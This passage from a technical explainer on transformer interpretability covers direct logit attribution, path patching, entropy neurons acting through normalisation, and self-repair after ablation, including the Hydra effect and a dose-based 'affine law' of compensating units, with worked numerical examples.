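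The researcher could add the absorbing features to the family, but they are hard to recognise. Someone screening features by their descriptions would have no reason to connect a feature for the word "short" with first letters. Ranking features by their effect on each prompt would find it, as it did for Chanin and colleagues. But removing the feature also removes whatever else it represents about "short", so the experiment no longer isolates the first letter. The researcher could avoid this by removing only the part of the feature that lies along the probe's direction, but that would test the probe's direction and no longer require the SAE.

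A better dictionary might help more. Changing only its size doesn't, because reducing one of the two main problems worsens the other. Smaller dictionaries lack more features, while Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser ones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Absorption also persisted in SAEs that replace the standard penalty with a fixed number of active features, and in SAEs that learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. Chanin and colleagues suggest methods that build in a hierarchy of features, but they did not test any.

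The usual SAE training objective does not favour features that affect the model's output. Menon and colleagues added a term that does, and the new SAEs often contained features that were both interpretable and causally effective. They call this a proof of concept, and they obtained it in the same two-layer models of artificial languages.

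## Direct effects, measured before later layers respond

Nearly all the ablations so far, whether of neurons, groups or features, measured total effects, because the rest of the model recomputed its output after the change. A researcher can also calculate a unit's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of a particular word, using only the model's weights and the activations from one ordinary run.

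### One neuron's contribution to a logit

After the last layer $L$, the residual stream at the final token position is the sum of that token's embedding $r_0$ and everything the blocks have added:

$$r_L = r_0 + \sum_i (a_i + m_i)$$

The model divides this vector by a normalisation scale $s$, which measures the vector's overall size. It then takes the dot product with the unembedding vector $u_t$ of each token $t$. Leaving out a constant that some models add, the logit is

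$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{r_L \cdot u_t}{s} = \frac{1}{s}\Big(r_0 \cdot u_t + \sum_i a_i \cdot u_t + \sum_i m_i \cdot u_t\Big)$$

(Models also rescale each coordinate by a learned amount, and some subtract the vector's mean first. Researchers can fold both steps into $u_t$.)

This isn't quite a plain sum, because $s$ depends on the whole stream. But McGrath and colleagues show that if $s$ keeps its value from the original run, every write contributes a separate amount to the logit. The output of an MLP block is itself a sum of the writes $h_k w_k$ of its neurons, so neuron $k$ contributes

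$$\frac{h_k \,(w_k \cdot u_t)}{s}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 on "The parents", its write vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the unembedding vector for "are", and the scale is 3. The neuron therefore contributes 2.5 × 0.6 / 3 = 0.5 logits. Zeroing the neuron while everything after it keeps its original value would lower the logit for "are" by 0.5. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

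A direct effect depends on the replacement value, just as a total effect does. If the neuron's average activation is 2.1, replacing 2.5 with that average lowers the logit by only 0.4 × 0.6 / 3 = 0.08. The direct effect also depends on the outcome being measured. A neuron that adds 0.5 to the logit for "are" and 0.3 to the logit for "is" changes the logit difference by only 0.2, which the researcher can calculate in one step by using $u_{are} - u_{is}$ in place of $u_t$.

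A neuron's direct effect depends on its activation as well as on which words its write vector promotes. The neuron may be inactive on the prompt, or its activation may be negative, which reverses the write. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) searched the weights of four models for directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, then patched each direction while the models judged whether statements were true. Some had no effect on the verdict, and others worked against it.

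### Groups and features on the same scale

The formula applies to anything that adds a vector to the residual stream. For a group $C$ of neurons, the researcher adds up the writes:

$$\frac{1}{s}\Big(\sum_{k \in C} h_k w_k\Big) \cdot u_t$$

For an SAE feature, the feature's activation and decoder direction take the place of the neuron's activation and write vector:

$$\frac{f_i \,(d_i \cdot u_t)}{s}$$

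This works unchanged if the SAE was trained on the residual stream or a block's output. If it was trained on the hidden activations inside an MLP block, each decoder direction is a pattern of neuron activations, so she has to multiply it by the down-projection first.

All the results are in logits, so she can compare units of different sizes. With a scale of 3, a feature with an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.375 contributes 0.5 logits, the same as the neuron above. So does a group of 50 neurons that contribute 0.01 each. But she should not add contributions from different levels, because the feature may consist partly of what the same neurons write.

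Contributions from all the units at one level should add up to the model's logit, which gives a check on the code. Some models normalise a block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the output before normalisation is the wrong size to use. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that ignoring this step in an OLMo model made the sum about three times too large. Correcting for it brought the ratio of the sum to the logit to 0.9999. Llama 3.1 normalises only the inputs to its blocks, and the uncorrected calculation gave a ratio of 1.0008.

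### Freezing the rest of the model

The formula is a shortcut for an experiment that researchers can also run directly:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the output of every block.
2. Run it again with the unit's activation changed.
3. At each later block, replace the recomputed output with the saved one.
4. Read the logits.

Because the later blocks cannot respond, this amounts to changing one term in the final sum. The researcher still has to decide whether to freeze the normalisation scale as well.

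*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares estimates of direct effects made with a frozen LayerNorm scale to those made with a recomputed scale, for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of text. The estimates differed by an average of 49% of the typical effect size (95% interval 30% to 66%). The difference fell to zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to divide by a constant instead of normalising.

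Both choices are valid. Freezing the scale measures what the write added to the logit in this run. Recomputing it shows how the logit would change without the write, including a slight rescaling of every other contribution, which can offset part of the loss. But a 49% gap is large enough that a paper reporting "direct effects" should state which kind it measured.

Baroni and colleagues found that gradient-based estimates of total effects were about as inaccurate in a model with normalisation removed as in an ordinary fine-tuned one. Other nonlinearities therefore probably cause most of the error.

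### Path patching

A unit can also have a direct effect on a later unit. If a later neuron's input is the dot product of the normalised stream with a vector $v_j$, an earlier neuron contributes $h_k (w_k \cdot v_j)/s'$ to that input, where $s'$ is the scale at that layer. The later neuron's input weights, $v_j$, replace the unembedding vector. An attention head has three such inputs: queries, keys and values. The values determine what the head copies.

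To follow an effect from one unit through another to the output, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching. They used it to find the 26-head circuit for the task with two names in GPT-2 small. A typical sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each sentence they made a second version with three unrelated names. Testing the path from a sender head to a receiver takes three steps:

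1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run the original sentence with the sender's output from the second one. Hold the other heads at their original values, and record the input that reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, change only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and let everything after the receiver respond.

With the logits as the receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect. Three of them copy the correct name to the output, and two lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues made the queries of the three copying heads the receiver, they found four more heads, which shift the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name. None of these four had a large effect in the logits test, because they influence the answer by changing where other heads attend.

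Wang and colleagues froze only the other attention heads, so a "direct" path in this method can still run through MLP blocks. A head could therefore have a direct effect by their definition but none according to direct logit attribution.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Its output is

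$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

where all four $x$'s are normally the same input. Each copy marks one route through the network. To test whether the later layer uses the earlier layer's output, the researcher changes $x_3$ to a different input and leaves the other three alone. The number of routes doubles with each layer, so a network with 24 such layers has about 17 million. She therefore needs a hypothesis about which ones matter.

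Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how models continue repeated text. In this account, one head marks each token with the token before it. A later "induction head" uses these marks to find where the current token appeared earlier, then copies what came next. In a small model with two attention layers, the paths in the simplest version of the account explained only 28% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths in which other early heads also process the tokens raised this to 49%. The simple account is therefore incomplete even for this model, and ablating the heads one at a time would not easily have shown this.

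### What a direct effect leaves out

A unit can directly affect a prediction only from the token position where the model makes that prediction. After "The parents of the boy", the model predicts the verb at "boy". A neuron's activation at "parents" has no direct effect on that prediction, even if the model depends heavily on it, because an attention head has to move the information to "boy".

A layer's direct effect also depends on its depth. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because most of what an early layer writes is used by later layers. Very late layers showed the reverse pattern, since few layers remain to pass their effects on.

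According to Ahmad and colleagues, direct logit attribution becomes less reliable with distance from the output. The arithmetic is equally exact at every layer, but a unit's direct contribution is weaker evidence of its role in an early layer, because more layers can then read, transform or cancel what it writes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the example of a head whose output points towards the answer only after a later MLP block has transformed it. No linear reading of the residual stream before that block can detect such a head. If a later head cancels or reverses a write, the direct effect can even have the opposite sign to the total effect.

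*Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports a related mismatch in one block of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.2. Each block's write pushed the logits one way, but the net influence it passed on from earlier changes pushed them the other way. A block can therefore push the logits toward an answer on the original prompt and still push them away from that answer in response to an earlier change.

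### Neurons that act through the normalisation scale

Some neurons in the final layer have a large effect on the output even though their writes barely change any logit directly. No later block can carry their effect, so it must come through the normalisation scale.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies the neurons that earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. They have unusually large write vectors, which training would normally shrink unless they were useful. But these vectors affect all the logits about equally, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

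Stolfo and colleagues picked six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small and compared them with 100 random neurons from the final layer. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in loss, once with the scale frozen and once with it free to change. The two measurements did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but freezing the scale removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

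In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix gives about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream almost no influence on any logit. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. This makes the stream larger, so the model divides everything else in it by a larger number.

Suppose "are" has a logit of 6 and "is" a logit of 3, with a scale of 3. If an entropy neuron raises the scale to 4, the logits fall to 4.5 and 2.25. The odds of "are" over "is" drop from about 20 to 1 to about 9 to 1, but "are" still leads. A researcher will miss this effect if they record only the preferred answer or calculate the neuron's direct contribution with the scale frozen.

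In ordinary use, this seems to work as a hedge against confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a 100-token passage twice in a row, which makes the second copy easy to predict. During the second copy, they held one entropy neuron down to its average level from the first, and the entropy of the predictions (a measure of the model's uncertainty) fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. They found similar neurons in models from four other families, up to the size of LLaMA2 7B.

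Baroni and colleagues later provided a strong test of the mechanism by ablating the same three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 medium and in their altered version, which divides by a constant instead of normalising. The ablation changed the loss only in the original model. The altered model was also more confident in its predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened the neurons' effect too, so normalisation may not account for the whole difference, but the effect disappeared completely only when normalisation was removed.

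It is less clear how much of a model's confidence these neurons explain. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in models before and after they were trained to be assistants, and concluded that the neurons cannot explain why the two versions differ in confidence. But neurons with the same weights can still be active to different degrees. Stolfo and colleagues also found that induction heads affect the activation of entropy neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up on this by investigating whether the neurons help control copying from the prompt.

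Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that shift every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This effect would not show up in the logit difference between two equally common words, even though the neurons affect the logits directly.

### Combining direct and total effects

Measuring both the direct and total effects of a unit narrows down the explanations for a null result. A direct effect without a total effect may mean that a later unit compensates when the first is removed, as in the earlier toy model. It may also mean that a later unit was already cancelling the first unit's output, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. For example, if Y = X + M and M is always −X, then Y is 0 whether X is 3 or 0, so X has a direct effect on Y but no total effect.

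The table below applies to one choice of unit at a time. For example, the 100 neurons that share a feature may each belong in the bottom right cell while the feature belongs in another. "Absent" means too small to distinguish from zero with the available measurements.

| | Total effect present | Total effect absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct effect present** | The unit's write changes the answer's score, and later units do not fully offset its loss. They may also use the write themselves. | Later units compensate when the unit is missing, or they cancel its write in the normal run. |
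| **Direct effect absent** | The unit acts through later units, as early layers and units at earlier token positions do, or it acts through the normalisation scale. | The unit may be irrelevant on these prompts. Alternatively, another unit duplicates its input to later layers, its effects along different paths cancel, its share of a group's effect is too small to measure, or the replacement value is too close to the original. |

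## How later layers offset an ablation

If a unit has a clear direct effect on the answer but removing it changes little, later components may be compensating. Wang and colleagues reported the first such case in 2022, in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They ablated the heads that copy the correct name to the output. Several later heads, which researchers call backup heads, then began to copy the name, and the two heads that normally lower its score lowered it by less.

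Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that these heads, despite the label "backup", also copy names in more general text without any ablation. They may contribute little on this task while the earlier heads are working.

McDougall and colleagues (2023) attributed part of the effect to copy suppression, in which a head in layer 10 lowers the logit of whatever token the model is currently predicting. Suppose the copying heads add 3 to the logit for "Mary" and this head subtracts 1. Ablating the copying heads removes the 3, but the model then predicts "Mary" less strongly, so most of the suppression disappears too. The logit falls by about 2 instead of 3, even though no other head has taken over the copying.

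### Ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in their 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts that test recall of a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the layer's direct effect would suggest. They had expected at least as much, since the ablation might also disrupt later layers.

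To find out where the difference came from, the researchers measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer before and after ablating one layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top answer's logit, also lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated.

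The total compensation is the sum of these changes over all later layers $l$:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_l \left(DE_l^{\text{ablated}} - DE_l^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly contributed 2 logits would therefore lower the answer's logit by only about 0.6. For attention layer 23 of 32, the lost direct effect predicted the size of the compensation well, with a linear fit explaining 92% of the variance between prompts. Nearly all the compensation for this layer came from later MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less. For earlier layers, a larger share came from attention layers contributing more.

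McGrath and colleagues write the toy cases of erasure and self-repair described earlier as two functions. Let $u$ be the input, let $x = u$ in the intact model, and let the output be $y = x + f(x, u)$. The later part of the network, $f$, can take either of these forms:

$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

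Setting $x$ to 0 has no total effect under either erasure or self-repair. Direct effects in the intact model distinguish the two, because an erasing unit already has a negative direct effect before the ablation, while a self-repairing unit contributes nothing until $x$ changes. The late MLP layers behave like partial erasure, and attention layer 20 behaves more like self-repair.

The self-repair function also requires more of the network than erasure does, because the later unit has to get $u$ by a route that bypasses $x$ and respond when $x$ is wrong. An erasing unit only has to read $x$ and write its opposite.

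### Why a model would compensate

Nobody ablates a model's layers in ordinary use, so parameters that help it withstand ablation seem wasted. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout causes the compensation, because it rewards a model for having substitute components. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation. It could still strengthen compensation in models trained with it.

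McGrath and colleagues offer another conjecture, which they did not test. If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that can work around the damage will have an advantage during training, even if the ability is useless afterwards.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that compensation may be a side effect of how models build up a prediction. On their "iterative inference" hypothesis, many layers revise a draft answer in the residual stream to reduce its error. For example, an early unit might write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so and also writes a signal that the copying is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the original signal stays in the stream, and the next head able to copy the name does so instead.

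Rushing and Nanda found some support for this hypothesis in GPT-2 medium, where one head contributes less to the correct token when its output is added to its own input. In GPT-2 small, they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the copying heads read, and the backup heads began to copy names. Both sets of heads therefore seem to respond to the same signal. However, they also observed informally that induction heads and the heads that mark each token with the one before it do not seem to have substitutes. The hypothesis may therefore apply only to some of a model's tasks, and they present it as speculation.

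### Ablating single heads on ordinary text

Fact recall and name copying are narrow tasks, and a whole layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time on general text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 logits and its replacement contributes nothing, so its direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

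Self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for an ablated head, occurred on average for many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, compensation was close to zero on some tokens and larger than the head's whole direct effect on others, where ablating a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's score.

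Compensation can also be negative, when later layers do worse without the head and its total effect exceeds its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage. If later layers compensate on half the prompts and do worse on the other half, the head's total effect, averaged over all prompts, could roughly match its direct effect.

They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but they identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

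### Neurons that stop erasing

One of these mechanisms works through individual neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer in Pythia-160M. For each of the tokens on which that MLP layer compensated most, they picked the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. They call such a neuron an erasure neuron and call its response to the ablation anti-erasure.

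A few neurons often had a large effect. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. After the researchers ablated one late head, the most helpful of them alone offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined.

But the neurons that compensated most varied from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens. Someone who averaged each neuron's response over all the text might conclude that no neuron compensates much, even if a few account for most of the compensation on each prompt.

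After the ablation, the direct effects of about 40% of the neurons in the final MLP layer changed by small but noticeable amounts that largely cancelled out. The total compensation from only the most helpful neurons can therefore be larger than the compensation from the whole layer. A few neurons can have a large effect on the answer without accounting for the layer's full response.

### Compensation by normalisation

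Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. These models run each layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so no block comes after the last layer's heads. Only the final normalisation can respond to their ablation.

Let $S$ be the normalisation scale in the intact model and $S'$ the scale after the ablation. If no later block responds, the logit changes by

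$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

A head that supports the model's prediction tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing its output shrinks the stream, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the model amplifies everything that remains.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, and the head contributed 0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not only to the head's small share.

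How much of the head's direct effect is visible after the ablation depends on the outcome measure. Suppose that "are" has a logit of 15, "is" has a logit of 12, and the head contributes only to "are". The rescaling also raises the logit for "is" by 0.24, so the difference between the two logits falls by 0.45. The logit difference therefore captures 90% of the head's direct effect, while the logit for "are" alone captures 42%. Rescaling distorts the logit difference more when the gap between the tokens is larger. For two tokens 10 logits apart, the same change in scale adds 0.2 to the difference.

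The result also depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the model could raise the correct token's logit even though that head had been supporting the token. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation scale, although the three methods had similar effects for at least one head in GPT-2 small.

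Across models, the paper estimates that normalisation offsets an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. This figure is rough because ratios on individual tokens were often extreme, and the average counts anything below 0% as 0% and anything above 100% as 100%. In some places, the paper also describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

### The dose axis

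Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that the later units that seem to compensate for an ablated unit already counteract it in the intact model. Ablation removes what they were counteracting, so no mechanism has to detect the damage or switch on.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the change. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with the unit and without it. A unit that switches on when something is missing could give the same two measurements as one that responds in proportion to the change.

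They used the true/false task described earlier, in which four models judge factual statements. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, they picked one or two neurons with a strong effect on the verdict, which they call the core. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint between them and $\Delta = a' - a$. They then set the neuron to

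$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron keeps its original value. At 0 it sits halfway between the pair, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it takes its partner's value.

Every ablation corresponds to a dose that depends on the neuron and the pair of statements. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.4 on a true statement, 1.6 on its false partner and 2.1 on average over a dataset.

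| Value given to the neuron | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its original value | 1 | 1 |
| The midpoint, 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| The dataset average, 2.1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Zero | −5 | 5 |

Zeroing this neuron makes it signal "false" more strongly instead of neutralising it. For the true statement, zeroing pushes the activation far past the value that signals "false". For the false statement, it makes the original signal five times as strong. If the two activations were closer together, the shifts would be even larger relative to the signal. This could easily happen with neurons like those Yavuz zeroed in the capitals task, whose typical activation was about 20 times their typical variation between questions.

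### Measuring a later unit at each dose

To see how a later unit responds, Ahmad and colleagues used one intervention inside another:

1. Run both statements with the core at the chosen dose, and record the later unit's activation on each.
2. Run the first statement again with the core at the same dose, but give the later unit the activation it had on the partner statement.
3. Subtract the resulting verdict margin from the margin in step 1.

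The verdict margin is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens, for example "true" minus "false". Step 3 gives the later unit's total effect, which is how much the unit supports the right verdict in a model with an altered core.

Repeating this at several doses gave results close to a straight line, which the paper calls the affine law:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

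Here $E_r$ is later unit $r$'s contribution. The first term is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how its contribution depends on the core. A counterweight is a unit with a negative slope, which works against the core's signal. A relay has a positive slope and passes the signal on.

For example, one late neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has a neutral contribution of about −1.79 and a slope of about −1.16, so the line predicts −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with a neutral core and −0.63 with an inverted one. The measured values for the intact and inverted cores were about −2.87 and −0.51. Inverting the core therefore raises the neuron's contribution by almost 2.4 logits, and a researcher who saw that gain in an ablation study might call the neuron a backup, even though it opposes the right answer throughout.

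The same equation can describe a unit that looks more like a backup head. If its neutral contribution is 0.5 and its slope is −0.4, it contributes 0.1 in the intact model and 0.5 once the core is neutral. The slope of its response to the core is the same at every dose, even though the increase makes the unit seem to have taken over.

### What the dose experiments found

Swapping the core's activations with those of the partner statement lowered the verdict margin, summed over the two statements in a pair, by 53% to 57%. Ahmad and colleagues describe the core as carrying that share of the verdict. But a swap removes the neurons' signal and also adds the opposite one, so if the effect on the margin is linear, neutralising the core would lower the margin by only about half as much.

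Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at ½ and −½. The lines predicted these new points fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

There is also evidence that the coupling comes from the model's weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes with the directions each later unit reads. Closer matches tended to go with steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. However, the match predicted the later unit's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so the relationship isn't specific to compensation.

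The next experiment used GPT-2 small and the task with two names. The core was two of the three heads that copy the correct name. Ten heads from the known circuit are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights. These were five backup heads, the third copying head, and the copy-suppression head, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times as steep as the next steepest. None of the circuit's 12 heads in the same or earlier layers showed a reliable response, as expected, since the altered heads cannot affect them.

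Two of the other three later heads did not measurably respond to the core. The third, which also lowers the correct name's score, had a curved response. This head seems to receive much of the core's signal through the copy-suppression head. When Ahmad and colleagues added the copy-suppression head to the core and controlled its dose too, the third head's response became nearly straight and almost four times as steep.

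### How much the affine law explains

The claim that 68 of 81 units follow the law rests only on each unit having a slope that differed reliably from zero. This shows that the units respond to the core, but not that each response is a straight line. For the points at ½ and −½, joining the neighbouring measurements gave more accurate predictions than the fitted line, and so did a curve through the three original points. Almost any smooth response looks roughly straight over a short enough range, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not favour a line over other smooth curves.

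A gradual average response doesn't completely rule out units that switch on suddenly. The researchers fitted the lines to averages over hundreds of prompts, and if a unit switched on at a different dose for each prompt, the average would still change gradually. Many of these units lower the right answer's margin in the intact model, which is better evidence that the opposition exists before any ablation.

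The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, beyond which most responses level off. In the example above, zeroing the neuron gives a dose of 5 or −5, so the law cannot predict the ablation's effect.

Ahmad and colleagues tested units whose weights promote or suppress recognisable words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. Their main results also come from a single task with one answer position. The test in GPT-2 small is valuable because other researchers had already chosen the heads and the task, but it is still narrow.

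The counterweights they found may also account for only a small part of self-repair. In three of the models, they restored about 6% to 11% of the margin that altering the core had removed. In a separate calculation, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B restored 17% on true statements and 25% on false ones. McGrath and colleagues' 70% figure covers all later layers on a different task, so it is not directly comparable, but the true/false results don't show that counterweights can explain compensation on that scale.

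### Whether the two accounts conflict

Rushing and Nanda's erasure neurons fit Ahmad and colleagues' description of counterweights well, because they oppose a head in the intact model and oppose it less when the head is ablated. The disagreement is over whether this reduced opposition explains self-repair in general.

Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed could come from uncontrolled doses, since the same ablation is a different dose on each prompt. But that wouldn't obviously explain why different neurons compensate on different prompts. This explanation is also hard to test on general text, because the dose axis requires pairing each prompt with another that differs in one known respect, and most ordinary passages have no natural partner.

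The papers also report different percentages for the effect of normalisation, but these measure different quantities. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, counting the amplification of the correct token's entire logit. Ahmad and colleagues say that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the total change in one later neuron's contribution. They checked one neuron in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model.

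Replacing a head's output with an unrelated one usually shrinks the residual stream, but swapping a neuron's activation with its partner's value need not, because it replaces one signal with another. At a dose of −1, the scale changed by less than 3% in five of the six combinations of model and statement type, and by about 7% in the sixth. Rescaling also cannot explain why several neurons switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it, mostly at large doses.

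The two results are therefore compatible. In an appendix, Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters for ordinary ablations and recommend freezing the scale when using them. That weakens the claim that self-repair has a single explanation, because normalisation can compensate without any counterweight neuron or head. As in their account, though, the ablation removes an effect that was already present in the intact model. A head's output enlarges the stream and so slightly reduces every other contribution to the logits, and removing the head removes that reduction.

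### What compensation does to results at each level

Later layers receive only the residual stream, so their response depends on the vector that an ablation adds or subtracts, regardless of the type of unit ablated. If removing an SAE feature and removing a group of neurons make the same change to the stream, later layers will compensate identically. Compensation differs between levels of analysis because their ablations usually change the stream by different amounts and in different directions.

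For single neurons, the main problem is that compensation makes small effects even smaller. If later layers offset 70% of every loss, a neuron that contributes 0.02 logits directly has a total effect of only 0.006. Detecting the total effect as reliably as the direct one takes about 11 times as many prompts, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the effect size. Large effects are easier to find despite compensation. Rushing and Nanda argue that the most important heads usually stand out enough to still appear in a circuit, but that researchers may wrongly include or exclude borderline ones.

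Compensation also distorts comparisons between single neurons and groups, and the direction of the distortion depends on how later layers respond. If their response levels off after large changes, they offset a smaller share of a group's lost contribution than of each neuron's, so the group's effect is larger than the sum of the individual effects. If a backup component responds only to large losses, it offsets part of the group's lost contribution but none of a single neuron's, so the group's effect is smaller than the sum.

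An ablated group can include neurons that compensate for the loss of others in the group. Suppose some neurons add 10 to a logit and an erasing neuron in a later layer subtracts 7 in response. Ablating the first neurons lowers the logit by 3, and so does ablating the later neuron with them. Now suppose the later neuron is instead a backup, which adds nothing in the intact model and 7 when the first neurons are gone. Ablating the first neurons again lowers the logit by 3, but ablating both lowers it by 10. A group can include its own compensators only if it spans several layers, since neurons in the same MLP block don't receive each other's output. Ablating one layer's neurons together therefore accounts for redundancy within the layer but leaves every later compensator in place.

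None of these studies ablated SAE features. Ahmad and colleagues came closest, since some of their later units were directions calculated from the weight matrices rather than single neurons or heads. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether the Hydra effect restores features as well as logits. After a researcher removes a "plural subject" feature, a later layer might raise the logit for "are" in some other way, or it might recompute that the subject is plural and write that information back into the residual stream. Applying Rushing and Nanda's formula to the feature would measure compensation in the logit for "are". To find out whether the feature had returned, the researcher would have to check the later layers, perhaps with another SAE. Menon and colleagues' null results could have come from such recomputation, since their models had a second layer that could have counted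 the remaining expressions again.

Zeroing an SAE feature may be better controlled than zeroing a neuron. Suppose the plural feature activates at 4 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent". The midpoint is 2, so setting the feature to zero on "The parents" is a dose of −1, the same as patching in its value from "The parent". This is within the range where Ahmad and colleagues found nearly linear responses, although they did not test SAE features. The advantage disappears if the feature is active on both prompts, as it could be if it responds to parents in general.

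## Neurons and learned features compared on the same tasks

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of unit at a time, on different tasks and models, so they can't show whether neurons or SAE features are the better unit. A few studies hold the task fixed and change the unit. Their results seem to disagree, largely because they use different criteria. One is how few units it takes to reproduce a behaviour. Another is how accurately a method can locate a variable the researcher named in advance, such as grammatical number. A third is how easily a person can say what a unit responds to. A unit can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, a direction fitted to carry grammatical number might locate that variable perfectly but be active on a mixture of text with no obvious common theme.

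### How few units a task needs

Arora and colleagues used the verb-agreement benchmark that Marks and colleagues built to study SAE features. It has four types of sentence, from simple ones like "The parents" to those like "The secretaries near the cars", where another noun separates the subject from the verb. For each type, Arora and colleagues ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of prompts that differ in whether one noun is singular or plural, then tested the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs.

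They measured faithfulness and completeness on a common scale. Let $m(C)$ be the logit difference when the units in a circuit $C$ work normally and all other units of the same kind take their average values. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$
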